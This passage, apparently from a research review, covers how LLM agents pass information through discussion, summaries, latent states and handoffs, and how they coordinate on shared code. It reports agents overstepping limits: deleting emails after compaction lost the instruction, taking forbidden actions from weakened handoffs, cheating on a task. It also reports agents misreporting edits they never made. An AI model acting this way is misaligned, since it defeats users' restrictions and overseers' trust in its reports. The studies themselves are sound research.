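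In their mathematical model, discussion can correct a group whose majority starts out wrong only if agents who disagree with the majority hide it less than γ/(γ + a) of the time. Here γ is the net rate at which agents who see dissent switch to the right answer, and a is how often agents who go along with the majority also give its answer when asked separately. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 55 per cent. Agents in the experiment could post only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round, so the results don't show how they would have argued in a free chat.

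A transcript can do harm when it lacks the decisive facts. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench discussions and then called the same model again to make the final decision. The model did worse with the complete transcript than with no notes. One reason is that the shared facts alone can mislead a model. In a control, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 5.6 per cent of the time when given only the facts that everyone shared, and 91.3 per cent when given only the private facts.

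Imel and colleagues also found that the deciding models used facts poorly once they had them. The models gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents, even though the researchers had given all those agents the same fact. On tasks where the useful facts were private, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. In a shared chat, five agents repeating one line from the same file could have a similar effect.

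### Turning a structure into sentences and back

A list of separate facts is relatively easy to put into words, but a nested structure is harder. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested whether prose preserves such a structure when the writer has to convey all of it. One model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem. For (A + B) × C, it could describe a bakery that makes A loaves in the morning and B in the afternoon and sells each for C dollars. A second model saw only the word problem and had to recover the expression. Algebra software then checked whether the two expressions were equivalent, so B + A counted as a match for A + B.

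The Apple researchers tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations. The best pair, with GPT-5 as writer and Gemini-3.1-Pro as reader, recovered 92.9 per cent of the expressions, compared with 88.5 per cent when the roles were swapped. The twelve models that anyone can download averaged only 9.4 per cent when paired with one another.

The shape of an expression mattered as well as its size. Expressions like A − (B − (C − D)) were harder to recover than others of the same size. Their subtractions have to be done from right to left, so the writer can't simply narrate them in the order they appear. An expression like ((A − B) − C) − D is easy to tell as a story, because a shop can have A crates and sell B, then C, then D.

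Suau and colleagues gave each word problem to all 16 readers. They attributed a failure to the reader if any other reader recovered the expression, since the text must then have contained it, and to the writer if none did. At least 73.6 per cent of failures came from the writer, though that figure includes many very weak writers. When one of the four leading commercial models was the writer, 60 to 97 per cent of failures came from the readers. So when strong models write for weaker ones, the reading probably needs more attention than the writing.

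In the same study, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85 to 88 per cent of the expressions from notations that keep the nesting explicit, such as JSON, but 65 and 70 per cent from the best writer's prose. This gap of 18 to 20 percentage points grew with the complexity of the expression. Models below 4 billion parameters did about equally badly with explicit notations and prose.

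Several features of the test make prose look worse than it would in a chat. The instructions banned mathematical symbols and allowed only two or three sentences, which is very little for eight nested operations. Suau and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and used a single, untuned set of instructions. The tasks were arithmetic expressions, plus a smaller test on logical formulas that gave similar rankings. Most work between agents has no such exact answer to check. However, the test covers only one handoff from writer to reader, and repeated summaries can lose more.

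Training reduces the loss. After about 3,600 examples with the same operations and shapes, all ten downloadable models wrote more recoverable word problems than the best untrained commercial model. Training on an unrelated set of operations improved nine of the ten by 3 to 17 points, but they all still scored below that commercial model.

### Passing internal states instead of words

Some researchers want agents to exchange internal states instead of words. Before a model writes a token, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It then writes one token, and the message omits the alternatives and their probabilities. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits, which is about 15 to 17 bits for common vocabularies. *Beyond tokens*, a survey of ways to send internal states directly,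 puts the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits.

This comparison exaggerates how much is lost by using words. The larger number is the storage that the state takes up, most of which may be useless to the receiver. The smaller number is for a single token, and a message can contain hundreds. The limit per token didn't cause either failure, since the connector question needed only one bit from each agent and A could have named the time zone in a word.

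In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their key-value caches, the intermediate results that let a model refer back to text it has already processed. The software places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, and only the last agent writes any text. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, Zou and colleagues estimate that expressing the same internal steps in text without loss would take 236 to 471 tokens per step, depending on the model's size. On nine benchmarks, the system was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than single agents and teams that used text, and it produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens.

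Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the first agent's thinking reached the second. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the second agent a cache from a different question. Qwen3-8B solved 93.68 per cent of school mathematics problems with either the correct cache or the wrong one. It could solve the problems alone, so it didn't need any information about the specific question from the first agent.

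The cache helped when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Qwen3-8B then answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, against about 24 per cent with a cache that lacked those facts. But it also got all 500 right when the researchers put the facts into its prompt as text. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the cache gave 84 to 86 per cent and the text almost 100. Cheng and colleagues included the text only to check that the task was solvable, not to compare it with the cache. The facts were so simple that text left the cache little or no room to do better. Of two other systems they tested, one passed on a little of the private information and the other none that they could detect.

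People can't read messages made of a model's internal states. Sender and receiver also need compatible models, or extra software trained to translate between them, and a stale or altered cache can distort later answers without leaving readable evidence. Where people have to check the work, *Beyond tokens* recommends sending a short text message alongside the internal state, with a cryptographic link between the two. On the evidence so far, reducing computation is a better reason to use internal states than improving fidelity.

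### When agents can paste code and tables

In an ordinary chat, agents can paste a script, a table or a diff, which avoids much of the loss that the Apple study measured. None of these experiments let them do that. Suppose the shop's monthly report leaves out refunds, unless they arrived after the month had closed, except for refunds on gift cards. As with a nested subtraction, a reader can attach the exception to the wrong condition. Three lines of code would make the rule unambiguous. Suau and colleagues recommend structured formats wherever the receiver can read them. The 18 to 20 points are therefore better understood as the loss from describing a structure that an agent could have pasted than as a loss from chat in general.

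If an agent pastes in everything it knows, the agent reading it has to find the relevant part. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, a complete manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model looked up the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times the allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right.

Omission is harder to fix, and it is the loss most likely to occur in an ordinary chat too. The HiddenBench agents could write whatever they liked, and the facts they left out were single sentences. Letting agents paste the original text doesn't solve this, because an agent that doesn't know the others lack a fact has no more reason to paste it than to write it.

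## What happens to rules and caveats when messages are summarised and passed on?

Most of the experiments on prose so far followed a single message or a short discussion. On a long job, agents also have to summarise what they have read, often many times, because their context fills up. An agent that restarts, or joins on the third day, needs a summary to catch up without reading all the earlier messages.

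When a context is nearly full, the software usually asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old context and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), most tools for running agents trigger it when 90 to 95 per cent of the context is in use. The models in their tests could hold between 400,000 and about a million tokens, but one run of a long coding task can produce several hundred thousand. In a shared chat, the other agents' messages add to that total.

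### What compaction drops

In one of Salle and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to rebuild a program from its behaviour. The instructions set three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. Although the request for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run lacked about 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth lacked 1.9 and the thirtieth almost 2.7. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

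Early compaction barely affected task scores for the two models with million-token contexts that had enough data. The agents could reread their code on disk, but the rules existed only in the context, so a team that looked only at the scores would not notice that the rules were gone. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

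The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, in which people had given agents 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries omitted 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a requested feature, an instruction not to touch a file leaves no trace in the code.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, a neutral message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13.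 In wider tests, compaction preserved only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 7 to 98 per cent depending on the kind of conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) also attributes the loss of safety rules to compaction deleting them, not to models overlooking them in a long context.

### How a condition becomes advice

A summary can also keep the subject of a rule but drop the requirement. Suppose an agent reviewing a software release writes, "Do not release before legal approves. Until then, keep it as a draft." A planning agent shortens this to "Release on Friday, legal approval pending." The next summary reads, "Everything is ready for Friday. Legal still has to look at it." A fourth agent, which has seen only that summary, writes, "Release on Friday and follow up with legal." All four messages mention legal, so searching the transcript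 for that word wouldn't reveal the change. Legal still hasn't approved the release, but the last message treats approval as a task for afterwards instead of a condition.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks like exporting customer data or sharing a document with a vendor. In each task, one agent read the full record and correctly identified something that blocked the action, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions. Another agent, which saw the handoff but not the underlying policy, chose an action from a fixed list. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Sun and colleagues counted a restriction as weakened if the handoff presented it as a caveat, postponed it, or left out information needed to act on it.

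| Condition for the handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction carried over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval deferred to someone later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated descriptions of the action as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan placed before the restriction | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
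| Apparent consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Compression that kept the schema | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs, but deferring the approval led to almost twice as many forbidden actions, probably because a deferral gives the next agent a reason to go ahead. One handoff described a missing security approval as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

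These percentages don't show how often restrictions fail in ordinary work. Most of the conditions deliberately pushed the writer towards a weaker version, and the third agent had instructions to treat caveats as no obstacle. One model also simulated the repeated compression by writing all the stages in a single response. In a smaller test, a light summary weakened 25 per cent of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. A normal two-stage handoff weakened all of them, and a forbidden action followed in 54 per cent of runs. The two procedures differed in more than the number of stages, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of retelling.

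How often agents broke the rules also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro with reasoning switched on chose a forbidden action in 58 per cent of its runs. GPT-5.4-mini never did so in 216 runs, although 23 per cent of its handoffs weakened the restriction.

When compression kept the schema (a fixed set of named fields), the automatic check found a weakened restriction in 27.8 per cent of handoffs, but the true rate could be well below that. The check most often flagged a handoff because it couldn't find who had the authority to approve. A separate model that audited the handoffs found a loss in only 2.8 per cent, and a panel of five other models often disagreed with the check about whether a handoff named the responsible person. If a handoff does leave out who can approve a release, the next agent won't know whom to ask.

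### Free text and typed fields compared

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of formats. It uses 36 scenarios in which an agent has to pass on a fact along with a limit on its use. For example, a coordinator needs to know that someone is unavailable but must not learn about that person's appointment with an immigration lawyer. The limits included restrictions on who may know something, bans on disclosure, claims of ownership ("Alex told me this privately") and hedges such as "not confirmed".

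The researchers tested four kinds of handoff, in which an agent summarised the conversation, forwarded it to a separate summariser, stored it in a shared memory, or wrote a report from it. They also tested five formats, ranging from free text to a typed schema with separate fields for facts, limits and context. A language model then scored each limit, giving full marks if it was intact, 75 per cent if it was paraphrased, 35 per cent if it was weakened and nothing if it was missing.

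| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 97.6% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| Free text with a mild length limit | 91.6% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Free text with an instruction to keep the limits | 95.9% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| Template with separate sections | 98.4% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Typed schema | 93.8% | 83.4% | 84.7% |

The typed schema did worse than plain free text for two of the three models. The template with sections and the instruction to keep the limits both did well for all three. Each figure is based on only 36 handoffs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Much of the schema's shortfall came from paraphrasing. With DeepSeek, 4 per cent of the limits disappeared completely in the schema, compared with 11 per cent in free text.

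Hardly any of these handoffs were shorter than the original. The scenarios averaged 29 words. GPT-5-mini's free-text handoffs were about three times as long as the conversations they reported, and its typed handoffs were more than eight times as long. When the researchers limited handoffs to one sentence of up to 25 words, the scores fell to between 56 and 69 per cent, while facts still scored 97 per cent or more. Claims of ownership scored lowest, at 29 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 8 per cent for DeepSeek, followed by hedges at 48 and 38 per cent. A guess can therefore easily reach the next agent as a finding. The researchers didn't test a typed schema under the same word limit, so it is unclear which format is better when space is short.

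When each agent recalled only part of the previous text, repeated handoffs lowered scores by 38 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 28 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. Leaks didn't rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the secret along with the rule that protected it.

### Rules that agents have to discover

The restriction on the release was known from the start, but agents also discover rules as they work, such as the conditions under which a program crashes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 56 small text-based worlds. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to find out by trial and error that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each attempt, or life, earns up to five marks. The designers could state all the rules of a world in 300 characters,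 and every model given such a statement averaged at least 4.6 marks.

Liu tested six models in two setups. In one, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth life.

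To find out where the knowledge went, Liu varied what the writer of a note could read and what the next agent received. These are the average scores over the last four lives for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What each agent had from earlier lives | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
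| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, with one agent playing all the lives | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played all the lives, so the change of agent caused no loss. Fitting the evidence into 300 characters lowered the score by about 0.8 marks. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.8, or 70 per cent of the total loss. That share was 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. Liu chose these worlds because the losses there were large. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 marks in the chain, and access to the record recovered 0.39 of those marks.

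Liu's explanation is that agents record conclusions in their notes, but some observations make sense only alongside others that later agents make. The writer doesn't know that such an observation matters and leaves it out, so the next agent can't combine it with its own. In Chu and Shen's terms, a sender can't select the right fact before anyone knows that it is relevant. A correct statement in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, but a missing statement appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time.

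Giving the notes more structure didn't help. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the score was 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. An ordinary note of 1,500 characters reached 3.83, probably because it had room for raw observations. Stronger models may not remove the problem either. The two strongest lost little in worlds they could work out within two lives, but a lot in harder worlds where the weaker models had learned little to pass on.

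Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the experiment, this record contained every screen and action but none of the agents' reasoning, so it was more like an action log than a chat transcript. A team that keeps only its chat transcript can't recover an observation that no agent posted.

### Taking over half-finished code

In coding work, the files preserve much of what an agent did, even if its notes omit it. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much the notes add. They interrupted an agent working on 75 software problems at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result, which gave 181 handoffs. A second agent then took over with the task description and the repository (the project's files). Depending on the condition, it also received a complete trace of the first agent's work, free-form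 notes, structured notes, or no history at all. The structured notes had fixed fields, including changed files, test evidence and remaining uncertainty, and software filled in some of these fields from the logs.

The table gives the share of problems solved after the takeover and the median number of events, meaning the second agent's actions and the results it got back.

| History received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Devstral-Small-2 |
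|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Any history saved the second agent a lot of work, because it no longer had to find out why a file had changed or which tests had failed. Free-form and structured notes performed almost equally well. Only Devstral solved a clearly larger share of problems with the notes. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already solved the problem and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution, so the solved rates overstate how often agents finished incomplete work.

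The raw trace led to the fewest events, but it made the median opening prompt 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. Over the whole takeover, Qwen read 811,000 tokens with the trace, 660,000 with structured notes and 602,000 with free notes. The two kinds of notes gave similar results, but format could still matter in other settings. The second agent had the full task description and could check the notes against the code, whereas an agent that reads "legal approval pending" may have nothing to check it against.

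Passing on more history can make results worse. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap model and a stronger one partway through coding tasks, keeping the edited files each time. When the stronger model took over, it did better without the cheap model's history. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72 per cent of the tasks without Claude Haiku 4.5's history and 69 per cent with it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 per cent without GPT-5.6 Luna's history and 68 per cent with it. In both cases, the stronger model did at least as well working alone from the start. For the Claude models, continuing from the full history cost $1.61 per task, while discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work.

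The effect reversed when the cheap model took over from the stronger one. Without the history, Haiku's success rate fell from 66 to 61 per cent and Luna's from 81 to 75 per cent. A summary can therefore help by leaving out a weak agent's wrong turns, but hurt by leaving out a strong agent's reasoning. Even without the history, the software gave the new model the original task description word for word. A team can likewise shorten the history of the work but copy the rules unchanged.

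### What a schema can protect

A schema prevents an omission only if it has a required field for the missing item. Sun and colleagues described each restriction with four fields: whether the action must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. With damaged handoffs, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 81 per cent of runs. Adding only the missing requirement, such as legal approval, reduced this to 73 per cent, while adding only the label that told the agent to stop reduced it to zero. An agent could therefore read in an "approvals outstanding" field that legal approval is missing and still go ahead, because the field doesn't tell it to stop.

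Free text can also carry a restriction if the wording is explicit. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents a sensitive fact with different warnings attached. GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases with no warning, 35 when told to "use discretion", and 2 when directly ordered not to disclose it. A typed list of who was allowed to know each fact reduced disclosures to zero, but the researchers had filled in the list themselves. Disclosures rose to 11 when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, and to 44 when the list's meaning was reversed.

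Software can avoid the retelling by keeping rules outside the summary. In their tests of compaction, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. A freeform chat could adopt this small piece of structure without changing how agents write to one another. But the list covers only instructions from users, so it would leave out a restriction that one agent had discovered and posted for the others.

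A schema can't supply a rule that no agent has worked out yet. It also doesn't stop a model from filling in a field wrongly, as happened with the status fields in the handoffs Sun and colleagues tested. Telling the next agent to check for authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions from 85 to 2 per cent, but 95 per cent of the handoffs were still damaged. Any later agent that relied on the same handoff without that instruction would run the same risk of taking a forbidden action.

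## Does a chat channel help agents who work in parallel?

In most of the handoff experiments, one agent stopped before the next began. A chat should be more useful when agents work at the same time, because each can warn the others about a change before they build on the old version. Testing this requires running the same tasks with and without the chat. The clearest tests use coding tasks, because software can check whether the agents' combined work runs.

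### Two features in one codebase

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues published the first large test of this kind, *CooperBench*, in January 2026. It has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code, and each receives a description of a different feature to add. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the two features can coexist, but their separate solutions for the features conflict in 77 per cent of the tasks.

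Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can't see the other's edits. It can write to the other agent at any time in ordinary language, and software puts the message into the receiver's context at the next step. Both agents are told that software will merge their work, and are asked to share their plans early, name exact line numbers, and send a final status message. After the merge, software runs the tests for both features. Joint success means the merged code passes all of them.

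Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded in 48 per cent with GPT-5 and 47 per cent with Claude. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty.

That comparison alone doesn't show that the chat was useless, because a pair has to merge its edits and a single agent doesn't. Khatua and colleagues therefore also ran the pairs with messaging switched off. The table gives the share of tasks passed after a plain merge, which fails wherever the edits overlap, and after software had tried to resolve the overlaps.

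| | Plain merge, no messages | Plain merge, messages | Overlaps resolved, no messages | Overlaps resolved, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

Messages helped with the plain merge because they kept agents from editing the same lines. But the merge software could resolve most overlapping edits anyway, by keeping both versions or using a small model trained to resolve them. After it did, messages made no significant difference for any model, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

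*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates are probably too low. But the gap between one agent and two also appears on valid tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent passed 26 of 47 valid tasks, and two agents working as equals passed 13.

The gap also appeared with GPT-5.5. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, which covers 50 tasks, a single agent passed 24, pairs that could only exchange messages passed 13, and pairs that could also share code passed 28. On the full benchmark, however, CooperBench (2026) reports 51 per cent for pairs that shared code and 56 per cent for a single agent.

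### Agreeing on the lines but not on the code

One failed task shows that agents can coordinate at length and still miss what matters. Two agents had to extend the same function, which groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines at the top of the function.

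The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about files, line numbers and who would edit which range. Agent 1 mentioned the correct default, but the agents never confirmed it with each other. Agent 2 then added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict and reported that the first one was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy. By Chu and Shen's three requirements, the channel had ample room for the fact and Agent 1 selected it, but Agent 2 didn't use it.

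Khatua and colleagues describe this as the difference between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what the code should do. Agents seem able to manage the first, judging by the message logs. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 per cent of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. Agents also referred to specific lines more often in runs without conflicts. These comparisons don't prove that early planning prevents conflicts, since agents may plan better on tasks that are easier to divide, but the pattern held in seven of eight difficulty bands.

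To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong beliefs about the partner (42 per cent).** One agent had clearly announced its plan, but the other carried on as if that code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. After the merge, the check was missing.
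- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

*AECP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coding agents, points out that in the first two causes the agents had communicated, but their later actions didn't match what they had said. These two causes account for 74 per cent of the failures. Clearer wording would not have been enough, because the receiver had the information or the sender didn't keep its word. Evidence in the message might have helped with broken promises. If the agent had pasted the lines it claimed to have added, its partner could have checked them.

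Khatua and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for the wrong beliefs. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model. But two agents working on separate copies can't verify each other's reports, so each has to rely on trust. The researchers haven't tested this hypothesis.

Hao Zhu, who led the study with Khatua, had expected models that can "speak English" to coordinate more closely. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), he said that the agents' fluency often masked failures instead, which is also a problem for people who rely on the chat. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section together with the first agent's code would cause a conflict. The partner replied in a cooperative tone that it would add the complete section, including that code. The merged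 file kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

Some pairs coordinated well. They agreed on who would do what and both confirmed it, divided a file at exact lines, or chose between two fully specified plans before starting. These exchanges were rare, and no one had instructed the agents to coordinate in these ways.

### Two developers who don't know about each other

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested newer models in a different situation. Two developers each give an agent a task in the same codebase, and neither developer knows about the other's request. Nobody has divided a larger job between the agents, so they have to discover for themselves that their tasks interact. The benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. The researchers built 27 pairs by hand,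 and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128.

In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same code in ways that software can't combine automatically, although a single solution can satisfy both. In one pair, the code is a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. Agent A has to replace the function's rules with stricter ones that reject accented letters, and Agent B has to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar". If B builds its option on the old rules while A replaces them, each version passes its own tests, but the merge fails. A correct solution splits the name at the dots and applies A's new rules to each part.

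In the 70 complementary pairs, the tasks depend on each other. For example, one agent teaches a security scanner to recognise a type of network switch, and the other uses that identification to label the switch's software. The agents have to agree on the format of that identification.

The researchers kept only pairs that needed this kind of coordination, so the results show how parallel agents fare when they interfere with each other, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

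The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requirements. Agents working in parallel had separate copies of the code. The researchers tried three ways of merging the agents' changes and counted a success if any of the three worked. In the table, cost is the weighted number of tokens relative to a single agent that has both requirements. Output tokens count five times as much as new input, and cached input counts a tenth as much.

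| Arrangement | Contradictory: passed | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: passed | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator that gives each requirement to a subagent | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Serial handoff: B starts from A's finished code | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
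| Parallel, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messaging and each other's requirements | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

On the contradictory pairs, the parallel agents usually passed their own tests, but their merged code usually failed. When neither agent knew about the other, A's code passed its own tests in 68 per cent of runs and B's in 92 per cent, but the merged code passed both sets in only 16 per cent. When the researchers gave each agent its own tests, both individual rates rose to 98 per cent, but the merged code still passed both sets in only 38 per cent of runs. A single agent that had both sets of tests passed them all in 98 per cent.

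Testing each half separately is an advance on earlier work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, relating to system design, misalignment between agents, and checks on the result. This list helps developers recognise a failure, but it can't show whether the agents would have succeeded without a partner. In ParallACT, 92 per cent of the single agent's failures came from code that didn't do what the tests required. When parallel agents failed on contradictory pairs, both halves worked separately in 58 per cent of cases, and nearly all of those cases ended in a merge conflict.

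For Opus 4.8, the chat made little difference. The agents succeeded on 8 of the 50 contradictory pairs when they were unaware of each other, 13 when they knew only that another agent was at work, and 10 when they could also exchange messages. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A larger sample shows a modest benefit. The researchers ran three open-weight models, each in two coding tools, on all 155 pairs. Compared with awareness alone, messaging raised average joint success from 19 to 24 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 58 to 66 per cent on complementary ones. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance when all six combinations are pooled, although few combinations showed a significant gain individually. Messaging also raised the average cost, from about the same as a single agent's to 1.30 times as much on contradictory pairs, and from 1.04 to 1.18 times as much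 on complementary ones. A single agent given both requirements passed 60 per cent of contradictory pairs and 72 per cent of complementary ones.

Even without messages, the serial handoff did much better, because B could read A's finished code. With the downloadable models, it did as well as a single agent on contradictory pairs. It cost about the same as running the agents in parallel, but in a large organisation hundreds of agents might have to wait their turn.

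Telling the second agent more about the first one's work didn't help. When Opus 4.8 could also see the history of edits, the share of handoffs in which an agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Judging by the transcripts, agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour to build on.

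### The channel or the knowledge

In the ordinary messaging condition, agents had to learn about each other's tasks through the chat. In the last row of the table, agents still had the chat, but each also received its partner's requirement word for word at the start. Joint success on contradictory pairs rose from 20 to 56 per cent, one pair short of the orchestrator's result. On complementary pairs, it reached 83 per cent, compared with the orchestrator's 77.

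Free text doesn't prevent agents from working out a joint solution. The agents could still write whatever they liked, and all 48 conversations about contradictory pairs that the researchers could analyse reached a concrete agreement. In 85 per cent of them, the agents decided who would own the contested code, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for runs without one. In 15 per cent of the conversations, one agent took over both tasks and the other withdrew, so a single agent in effect did the work.

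Knowing each other's requirements may not account for the whole rise from 20 to 56 per cent, because the researchers changed other things at the same time. They told the agents that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, asked them to solve the tasks jointly, and gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. In the ordinary condition, agents learned only that another agent was working on "a related requirement", and they could check for messages but not wait for one. The researchers also didn't test agents that knew each other's requirements but had no channel, so the experiment can't show how much the chat added to that knowledge.

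The comparison with the orchestrator isn't exact either. The orchestrator could run its subagents one after the other and had to leave a single combined version of the code, while the chatting agents worked on separate copies and depended on a merge at the end. Despite this, the chatting agents did almost as well, but they cost more. On contradictory tasks, they cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent, compared with 1.58 times for the orchestrator. The difference was much smaller on complementary tasks, at 1.31 times for the chatting agents and 1.18 for the orchestrator. With the downloadable models, the informed pairs again roughly matched the orchestrator on contradictory tasks (48 per cent against 46) and again cost more.

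Given these results, free text itself is unlikely to have caused the failures in the ordinary chat. A requirement in ParallACT is short enough for an agent to paste into a single message. The instructions asked agents to share their intentions, interfaces and assumptions, but not the requirement itself. Agents could have sent the missing information through the chat, but nothing ensured that they did. The same was true in the HiddenBench experiments, where agents left out facts that would have fitted into a sentence.

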